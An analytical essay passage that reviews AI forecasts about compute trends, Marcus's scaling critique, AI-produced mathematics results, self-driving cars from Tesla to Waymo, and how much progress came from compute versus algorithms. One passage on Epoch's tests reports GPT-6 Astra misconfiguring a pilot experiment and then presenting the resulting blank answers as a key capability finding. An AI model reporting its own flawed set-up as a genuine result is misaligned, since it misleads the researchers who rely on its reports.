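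Carey agreed that the trend had to end within 3.5 to 10 years, but he pointed out that in less than four years, if it continued, the largest experiment would use more compute than simulating a human brain for 18 years, on a mid-range estimate of what that requires. The forum post *On AI and Compute* also raised the possibility that AI systems might overtake the brain's computing power before the trend became too expensive to continue. The same extrapolation therefore supported both a forecast of an AI winter and a reason to worry about AGI in the 2020s.

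Jerome Pesenti took the cost argument to a wider audience. In July 2019, he cited OpenAI's tenfold figure and said that more compute still brought gains but that progress would slow, "because you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year", according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019). The better-known version came that December, in an interview that Wired headlined *Facebook's Head of AI Says the Field Will Soon ‘Hit the Wall’*, though Pesenti had said "at some point", not "soon". Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* quotes him as saying that not every area had reached the limit of scaling, but that in most places researchers now had to think about costs and get the most out of the compute they had.

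By then, the largest training runs had already stopped following the trend. The 2021 forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas a doubling time of 3.4 months implies more than ten doublings. OpenAI had fitted its trend line to selected well-known results, ending with AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of compute. This selection probably made the line too steep. Sevilla and colleagues later found that compute doubled about every six months for notable systems in general and about every ten months for the largest.

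The next table shows the effect of changing only the doubling time. It keeps Carey's starting cost of 10 million dollars in mid-2018 and his two rates for falling prices.

| Compute doubles every | Growth in compute per year | Cost of the largest experiment in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (Carey's figure) | 11-fold | 1 trillion to 16 trillion dollars |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 3 billion to 43 billion dollars |
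| 10 months | 2.3-fold | 60 million to 900 million dollars |

The cost reaches a trillion dollars only with the fast doubling time. At the slower rates, the largest experiment stays within the budget of a big technology company.

The sceptics were right that tenfold annual growth in compute was unaffordable. OpenAI was wrong to think it might well last several more years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman was further off when he told a committee of the US House of Representatives to expect five more years of it. But the slowdown did not bring an AI winter. GPT-3 appeared during the slowdown, using little more compute than AlphaGo Zero. The forecast of a winter had assumed that once compute stopped growing tenfold a year, nothing else would keep AI improving or investors interested.

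Pesenti was right that growth would continue more slowly, but his firmer claim, that no experiment would ever cost nine or ten figures, now looks wrong. In November 2026, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cited a report that the Claude 5.5 family of models had cost 10 billion dollars to develop. That sum covers several models and much besides their final training runs, but if even a hundredth of it went on one run, that run cost 100 million dollars, a nine-figure sum. Pesenti misjudged how much companies would be willing to pay, a factor that Gwern's curves left out.

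### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus gave a different reason to expect a limit. In March 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus, an essay whose title became a slogan for both sides. He thought that deep learning recognises patterns and that more of it would not produce reliable reasoning. He did not think money or chips were the main problem.

His immediate target was the scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. He objected that these laws are only observed regularities, which may break as Moore's Law arguably had, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding. He also suggested that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". DeepMind had found that models larger than GPT-3 improved little on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common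 sense, and Google had found that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

Marcus also gave examples of deep learning failing. He and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a computer game that builds a new dungeon every time, a program of hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one. Marcus thought this was because players cannot memorise a dungeon they have never seen.

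As a remedy, he proposed hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the older approach in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra. Such systems could use the large amount of knowledge people have already written down in symbolic form, do arithmetic reliably, and be easier to inspect and verify.

Marcus hedged about when scaling would reach its limits, using "may" and "perhaps", but the essay's title, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", had no such hedge. By his own account, OpenAI was demonstrating GPT-4 to Bill Gates by August 2022, five months after the essay appeared, and Marcus has since called that model a "huge advance". Scaling therefore produced at least one more large improvement after he suggested that it might be running out.

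Later that year, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied to Scott Alexander, who had put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 60%. Marcus put it at 90%, with an 80% chance that symbol manipulation would be part of the answer. He gave existing kinds of network less than a 20% chance of reaching AGI with reliable reasoning only by scaling up. He cited a paper with 442 authors on BIG-bench, a huge set of tests for language models. The paper found that many abilities improve with scale but that others "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone". Marcus also conceded that large language models had "a little bit more headroom".

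Predicting that scaling alone will not reach AGI is different from predicting that progress will stop. Scaling could bring years of improvement and still fall short of AGI, and developers could also make progress with other methods. Only the prediction that progress would stop is hard to reconcile with what happened after 2022.

Marcus now defends the narrower prediction. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was "about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". At the start of 2025, he argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that events had vindicated this prediction. He pointed out that leading figures in the industry now agreed that pure scaling, by which he meant adding data and compute to existing designs, was not enough. Two and a half years after OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Gates, there was still no GPT-5. Developers had turned to new techniques, as he had said they would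 need to. He admitted that he had not foreseen how well Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for compiling reports, might work.

### Whether reasoning models bear him out

OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined the new techniques of reasoning training and heavy use of test-time compute. In reasoning training, a model writes out long attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding exercises, and training reinforces the attempts that reach correct answers. Test-time compute is the computation used when the model answers a question, which can include writing thousands of tokens of working before it replies.

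This supports Marcus in one respect. He said scaling had failed to improve several abilities, including reasoning, and developers made large gains in reasoning by changing the training rather than simply building a bigger GPT-4. Those gains don't show that a bigger GPT-4 would have failed, because developers switched to the method that gave more improvement for the money. Marcus also pledged to post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was "just like GPT-3" but bigger could follow whole novels and films. That pledge will probably never be tested, because nobody is building such a model.

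The evidence for Marcus's remedy is weaker. He counts R1 as partly symbolic because its training used explicit rules to check some answers, but a large neural network still does the reasoning, producing one token after another. AlphaGo Zero also learned from a fixed rule, the one that decides who has won a game of Go. If a rule for checking answers makes a system hybrid, deep learning was already hybrid in 2017, and most of the essay's criticism of it would not apply.

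In 2022 he had proposed a stricter test. He would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system that could read and write a symbolic memory. Current agents partly meet this test, since they run programs, save notes and send proofs to checking software, but the language model still determines what they do at each step.

Test-time compute is also a poor example of progress without scaling, since it improves answers by using more computation. Marcus himself described it as a new proposed scaling law. It can also be expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model.

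Models can improve without working longer on each task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

The defence therefore supports the modest claim that developers would find enlarging GPT-3's design insufficient and would add something. It does not show that returns were already running out in early 2022, and it gives little support to the idea that symbols were the missing ingredient.

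### Mathematics in late 2026

Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning struggled "even in domains as orderly as arithmetic". The same year, Gwern listed mathematics among the fields that might surprise people next, because language models were getting better at code and could combine it with step-by-step working and search. Aaronson had told Pinker to watch for original mathematical proofs by the end of the decade.

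On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), about 63% solve the problem completely and another 27% settle special cases. Of the 372 results, 42% come with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

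Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost 100 to 1,000 dollars of computing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. The results therefore did not depend on unlimited spending at test time.

Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so a search through huge numbers of possibilities for lucky counterexamples would not explain most of them. Some specialists saw real invention in the rest. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from Roman Sauer, whose papers had used an unusual construction from ergodic theory. He found the same construction in OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had found new uses for a known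 trick, which is much of what mathematicians do.

On 20 November the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was also proved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) credits the proof to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, and recalls that a few years earlier people had mocked leading models because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected some uses to follow once people understood the new ideas in them.

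Models have also kept improving at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. As in NetHack, the layout changes every game, so memorising past games isn't enough.

### Ordinary work

These methods suit mathematics because a program can often check the answer. Marcus observed in 2025 that reasoning models had improved mainly in areas such as coding and mathematics, whereas GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in almost every area. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own office work show that progress is still uneven.

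*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It graded the output by the standard it applies to employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. The models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worse when it called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design feasible experiments.

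When Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do, though a careful junior researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six newer models tested in November met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

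These weaknesses are real and fit Marcus's view that something is still missing, but they don't suggest that deep learning has stopped improving. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He writes that its gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations.

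Deep learning kept improving as it was scaled up, contrary to the prediction that it would soon stop. The prediction that scaling alone won't produce AGI hasn't been refuted, because nobody has yet built a system that everyone accepts as AGI.

Marcus's recent warnings are mostly about money. He thought an AI bubble had peaked in September 2025, and later wrote that 2026 would probably be the year it fell apart, because unreliable systems could not earn enough. By 13 November 2026 he judged that things were "starting to fall apart". He pointed to price wars, scarce profits and the rising cost of training, and allowed that the technology might be improving, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Investors could still cause an AI winter for these reasons while the systems kept improving. Pesenti had also thought that cost would be the limit, at a time when an experiment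 cost a few million dollars.

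## What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars were a practical test of both inferences from the hardware-only view. Between 2016 and 2018, optimists claimed that the necessary hardware was already in place, while sceptics took the cars' poor driving as a sign that deep learning was failing. The optimists were about a decade early, and the sceptics drew too broad a conclusion from one difficult task.

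Engineers grade driving automation in levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road at all times. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver, though it may work only in certain areas or weather. Level 5 has no such limits, and no company claims to have reached it.

### Tesla's promise about hardware

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all the cars it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, at a safety level "substantially greater than that of a human driver". Each had eight cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a new computer. *Tesla Says All Vehicles in Production Capable of Self-Driving* (Hull, 2016) reported that the computer had more than 40 times the power of the previous one. Elon Musk told reporters that software testing and regulatory approval would take time, but that "the foundation is laid" (Ferris, 2016, *All Tesla vehicles being produced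 now have full self-driving hardware*). He planned a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

Tesla reasoned much as Moravec had, expecting the software to follow once the hardware was good enough. It never claimed that it needed only hardware, but to promise that the hardware would be powerful enough, it had to guess how much computing power a program that did not yet exist would use.

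The drive across the country never happened. Musk said in February 2018 that Tesla could have done it, but only with specialised code for that one route. He expected the neural networks to look like a "lame driver" for a long time and then suddenly become very good. Piekniewski, who quotes the remark, pointed out that three months later Tesla's Autopilot still could not recognise a traffic light or navigate a roundabout.

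Tesla began fitting its cars with a new computer, Hardware 3, in 2019 and another, Hardware 4, in January 2023. It repeated the promise for Hardware 3 and charged buyers up to 15,000 dollars for the Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, according to Electrek (2026). In April 2026 Musk admitted that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive without supervision. About 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras, according to Quartz (2026).

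Musk said the limit was memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. A driving network has to process new camera images many times a second, and each time the processor needs the network's parameters. Bandwidth therefore limits how large a network the car can run fast enough to be safe. Hardware 3 has an eighth of the bandwidth of Hardware 4. Tesla has produced a cut-down version of the software for owners of the older cars. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes this as distilling the newer version's driving behaviour into the older computer. The cut-down version still requires an attentive driver.

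So Tesla went wrong by underestimating how much computing power driving needs, and someone who believes AI progress is only computing power could count that as support. The mistake was costly because the computer is inside the car. A company whose language model needs more test-time compute can run it on other servers, but Tesla has to replace the computers in millions of vehicles. Tesla now says that Hardware 4 is sufficient, but Electrek points out that it has kept revising that computer too.

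### Nvidia and end-to-end learning

Nvidia, whose graphics chips most developers use to train neural networks, promoted a more radical idea called end-to-end learning. Self-driving systems usually use separate programs to identify objects, predict how they will move and plan a route around them. In end-to-end learning, a single network learns to turn camera images into steering and braking commands by imitating human drivers, so engineers don't have to tell it what a pedestrian or a lane is. If the method worked, better driving would mostly require more recordings and more compute, which makes it the closest idea in this field to the hardware-only view.

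The early results were bad. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the moments when a human takes over. Piekniewski found in the reports for 2017 that Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without one. He doubted that anyone still believed end-to-end learning would solve driving.

In the same year's reports, however, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, averaged about 5,600 miles between disengagements. Companies test on different roads and use different rules for when a driver should step in, so these figures can't rank them precisely. But Waymo's lead over Nvidia was more than 500-fold, which is too large to be explained by differences in reporting. Nvidia's result showed that one approach was immature, while Waymo's cars were already driving far better.

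Piekniewski also objected on theoretical grounds. A camera image contains a huge amount of information, while the driver's response amounts to a few numbers. A network that learns only from those numbers can easily pick up patterns that match the right steering angle by accident. He still liked that the method skipped the step of naming what is in the image.

Tesla later rebuilt its driving software around end-to-end learning, the idea that Piekniewski believed in 2018 everyone had abandoned. It released the new software, version 12, widely in 2024, and its cars improved. The approach needed far more data and compute than Nvidia's test car had. Even so, Tesla is well behind Waymo in driving without supervision.

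### The crash in Arizona

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Piekniewski called the accident "by far the biggest pin punching through the AI bubble". A preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the system had spent seconds classifying the object ahead as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. This struck Piekniewski because the system only had to avoid hitting it.

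He argued that people do this in the opposite order. A driver swerves around an obstacle by reflex and afterwards works out what it was. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution has refined the underlying skills, such as judging speed and predicting how others will move. People can't easily put these skills into words, so researchers rarely measure them or train networks to have them.

This is a reasonable criticism of Uber's software, but the same NTSB report describes another cause. Uber had switched off the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving, to prevent erratic braking. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but the system had no way to alert her. The software detected the need to brake hard 1.3 seconds before the impact, and the car did not brake. The accident is therefore evidence about Uber's safety engineering at least as much as about deep learning.

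Piekniewski saw self-driving cars as evidence about the whole field. He thought deep learning's weaknesses were most visible in driving because it was a real application and not a game. This view and his claim that scaling had stopped helping led him to predict an AI winter.

Many of the companies did fail. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and Apple and Lyft also gave up. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran a public robotaxi service in San Francisco until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024. An investor who acted on Piekniewski's warning about self-driving cars would have avoided large losses, unless the company they passed up was Waymo.

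### A pessimist who reasoned from deployment

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was also pessimistic about self-driving cars in 2018, for different reasons. On 1 January that year he published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he estimated separately the speed of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment, and change across the economy. He thinks many people assume these all move at the same speed. He based his estimates on 42 years of watching AI and robotics, and they did not depend on whether chips or ideas drive progress.

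Most of Brooks's predictions give a year before which something will not happen. The table lists those about driverless taxis, with his judgements from the January scorecard and from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), which he wrote in the middle of the year.

| Prediction made in January 2018 | Not before | Brooks's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | San Francisco's services of 2023 do not count, because staff intervened |
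| Such services in 10 major US cities, over wider areas, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | The dual use of cars is unlikely before 2050 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, and safe to call 18 months early |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Waymo's service "looks and feels like this", but has humans in the loop |
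| Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | No verdict yet |

A prediction that something won't happen before a certain date can be proved wrong only if it happens sooner, so anyone could build an excellent record by always naming distant dates. Brooks deserves credit because others were predicting early success at the time. He keeps a chart of 20 forecasts by industry executives, most of them for dates around 2020. The dates for 18 of these had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none of the 18 had come true.

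Brooks's dates were also close enough to be informative. Waymo began carrying the public without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix in late 2020, a few months before the first date in the table. It passed ten cities in 2026, a year after the second date, though its cars are not used with drivers at other times. The prediction about 50 cities also looks likely to hold. Brooks reasoned that Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to 50 during 2027 to prove it wrong. Even from the 14 cities it had reached by September 2026, Waymo would need to expand to about three and a half times as many in little more than a year.

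When Brooks was wrong about change on the roads, he usually predicted too much of it. He thought some major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now sees a serious risk that this prediction will prove wrong.

### Do Waymo's remote staff make a difference?

Brooks's prediction for 2032 matters most for judging him, because Waymo appears to have refuted it. By the end of 2024, people in San Francisco could order a car with nobody in it and ride between places of their choosing. Brooks acknowledges that this looked like what he had predicted, eight years early, but he discounts it because people still help the cars.

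Brooks describes three groups of people who help Waymo's cars. Customer service agents take calls from passengers inside the car. Remote staff look through the car's cameras and give it instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers earn about $20 to go to a stranded car and fix a simple problem, such as a door that a passenger left open. Waymo doesn't publish how often remote staff step in, but Brooks writes that it is believed to happen every few miles.

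A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed part of this arrangement. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Stopped cars blocked junctions across the city, and Waymo paused the service.

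Brooks takes the episode as proof that the cars depend on people, but it also suggests that this dependence isn't very heavy. He estimates that perhaps 1,000 cars were on the road. If each car had its own remote driver, a surge of requests could not have created a queue. The staff could fall behind only because there were far fewer of them than cars, so the cars normally do nearly all the driving themselves.

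His second objection is closer to what he wrote in 2018, when he specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, as a conventional taxi offers. After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that Waymo chose where to collect him and rarely stopped right at his house. The difference is real, but small for most passengers.

Brooks has not applied his standard evenly. For the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services with remote help, because he would be right either way. He did not count them for the 2032 prediction, where doing so would have made him wrong. His 2018 prediction was about a "driverless" service and did not mention remote assistance, although he says everyone then understood the word to exclude it. He missed by about eight years on the ordinary meaning of the word, but on his own meaning, nobody outside the companies can tell whether he was wrong until they publish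 how often their staff intervene.

Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis become profitable, since removing the driver saves little money if the taxi needs a large staff elsewhere.

### The services in late 2026

Waymo's public service reached 14 US cities at the start of September 2026, when it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company usually admits people on a waiting list first. It opened Dallas to everyone in August, after nearly 150,000 people had ridden there since February (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*), and opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone in October. Later that month, it expanded its coverage by nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in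 5 cities*).

Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates, which add up to more than 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco. That is about twice the total Brooks cites for August 2025.

The best figures on rides come from California's regulator. According to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which can make it hard for the service to make money even if the technology works.

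The most careful safety comparison comes from Waymo's researchers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with the crash records of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report crashes to the federal regulator, so others can check its crash count.

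By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. That is too few to compare deaths directly, because American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles and would average only two or three over that distance.

The study also covered only surface streets. Waymo later began carrying passengers on freeways, and Brooks reports that it stopped on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents. But its August announcement said that driverless testing on Dallas freeways would begin soon. Brooks also blames Waymo's cars for an hours-long traffic jam in San Francisco on 4 July.

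Tesla has made much less progress than Waymo. Musk forecast that Tesla's robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of 2025. By July 2026 its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor on board, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million, less than a hundredth of Waymo's total six months earlier.

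Tesla lists unsupervised taxi service in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a safety driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that most of the service zones are small and that the cars largely avoid highways. Buyers in 2016 expected a car that would drive them anywhere. Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for the second quarter of 2027, at first only inside the same zones and only if the owner adds the car to Tesla's taxi fleet.

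Brooks underestimated how soon Tesla would deploy its Cybercab, a taxi built without a steering wheel. In January 2026 he thought any realistic deployment was years away. Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin on 3 September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, though the US safety regulator was still questioning how the company had certified the vehicle.

### What made the cars work

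Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They drive in areas the company has mapped in detail, and they can request help from people. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and has tried to build a system that could drive anywhere without detailed maps.

Tesla's record suggests that data and compute are not enough to produce a driverless car. Its customers have driven billions of miles with its software under supervision, and it more than doubled the electrical capacity of its training computers in Texas in the first half of 2026. Yet Waymo, with more sensors, better maps and a narrower task, removed the driver years earlier. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo also had a long head start and could draw on Google's computing power and researchers, but its lead is hard to explain by compute alone.

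Waymo's research shows that more compute helps. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), its researchers trained transformers on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how the car and the road users around it would move. Prediction errors fell steadily as training compute grew, following the same type of formula as in language models. Bigger models also did better in simulated drives, where each decision changes what happens next. The simulated results matter because a model can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly once its own small mistakes add up.

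The researchers found that, to make the best use of a growing compute budget, the model should grow one and a half times as fast as the dataset. They also found that a small model could match a larger one by generating many possible futures and grouping them, but that beyond a certain point the larger model needed less compute for the same quality. A car's onboard computer limits the choice between the two, and the same constraint affected Tesla cars with Hardware 3.

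The study covers one part of the system. It assumes that the sensors have already detected the other road users, and it measures average performance, whereas safety depends on rare events. In a 2021 talk, Drago Anguelov, then Waymo's head of research, said that getting machine learning to handle situations it has almost no examples of was still an unsolved problem. Waymo therefore combined learned models with rules and knowledge supplied by experts.

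Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, calls the effort to deal with rare events a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. In his experience, each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He had an almost perfect ride in a Waymo prototype in about 2014 and thought the product was close, but it took another decade to reach the public in several cities.

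A simplified calculation shows why driverless cars could arrive slowly even if training compute grows steadily. Suppose the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of training compute. Cutting failures tenfold then takes 100 times the compute, or a little over three years' growth if compute doubles every six months. Going from a failure every ten miles, roughly where Nvidia's car was in 2017, to one every 100,000 miles would take about 13 years. The square root is an assumption, and better methods or sensors would shorten the time. But under this assumption, optimists could see the cars improve every year and sceptics could still see frequent failures, while the developer remained more than a decade from removing the driver.

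### Whether the delay was evidence about AI in general

Piekniewski's inference from cars to deep learning as a whole holds only if driving is a typical task, but mistakes in driving are unusually harmful. OpenAI's mathematics model made progress on only about one in eleven of the problems it tried, and it was still impressive because a failed attempt does little harm, whereas a car that completed so few of its journeys would be useless.

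Language models could therefore become useful long before they were reliable. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, while the car companies were missing their deadlines. Anyone who had predicted progress in language models from progress in self-driving cars would have expected very little.

Self-driving cars also spread more slowly than software. Waymo has to buy vehicles, build depots, map streets and satisfy regulators in each new city, whereas anyone with an internet connection can use a new language model on the day of its release. The delay in self-driving cars thus came from a technical problem and several practical ones, and only the technical problem provides much evidence about what deep learning can learn.

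Self-driving cars failed in unfamiliar situations because neural networks are often unreliable where they have few training examples, and the same weakness appears in other work. Karpathy expects software that handles people's private data to need its own "march of nines", the slow progress from 90% reliability to 99%, 99.9% and beyond. The record of the cars is a reasonable guide to how long it takes before people can leave an AI system alone with a task where errors are dangerous, but a poor guide to when a system will first be able to do the task. Pinker saw the engineers' caution with cars as a reason not to fear AGI, but his argument relied on developers continuing to wait for that reliability.

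Brooks's method has the same limit. It worked well for self-driving taxis, but in 2018 he also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, although they are deep learning on a larger scale. He admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date.

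## How much of the progress came from compute

Large language models combined a new design, the transformer, with far bigger training runs, so people can describe them either as a new idea or as old methods on a larger scale. Researchers use the term compute-equivalent gain for how many times more compute the old method would need to match a new one. A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute has a gain of three.

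### A first division of the credit

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months. Most later work starts from this estimate. Ho and colleagues collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's size and amount of training text. They fitted a formula in which loss falls with model size, dataset size and publication date. They counted any improvement explained by the date, after allowing for model and dataset size, as algorithmic progress.

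At that rate, better methods produced a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew about a millionfold. The simplest way to divide the credit is to count powers of ten, because the two factors multiply. A million is six powers of ten and 22,000 is about 4.3, so compute gets 6 out of 10.3, or 58%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in compute at seven powers of ten, which would raise its share to 62%. This split counts the use of more text as compute and the use of better text as a better method.

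These shares are less exact than they look. The eight-month figure has a margin of error from about 5 to 14 months, which alone could put compute's share anywhere from 47% to 71%. Ho and colleagues also observed no gain as large as 22,000, or even 10,000, between any two models in their data.

Another problem is that developers don't choose the size of their training runs at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a company with weak methods may use more data to keep up, while one with excellent methods may not need to. Extra data then appears to help less than it does, and the formula overstates the effect of better methods. There is some evidence of this bias, since loss falls with the amount of data raised to a power of about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays the same, but only 0.04 in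 Ho and colleagues' data.

If this bias explained the whole difference, methods would have improved nine times more slowly than estimated. The factor of 22,000 would shrink to about three, and compute's share would rise to 93%. Whitfill offers the ninefold figure only as a first guess and notes that the bias would be in the opposite direction if the companies with the best methods also had the most data.

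### Testing the methods one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the rule for each unit's output or the way the network represents word order. Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain. They also compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for text before 2017.

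At small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, produced a combined gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76 times. That left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

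They found most of the missing gain when they varied the amount of compute. They trained a range of models of each design, none with more than 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's loss falls faster, so its gain over the LSTM grows with compute. Setting the two losses equal shows that the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, from about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 90 at 10²⁰.

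The other components they tested had no such effect. A transformer whose main parts were replaced with early versions improved with scale almost exactly as a modern one did.

They identified one more change whose value depends on scale, in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and others at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, so that ten times the compute would mean about five times the parameters and twice the text. In 2022 Hoffmann and others at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The older advice made little difference for small models but became increasingly wasteful as models grew.

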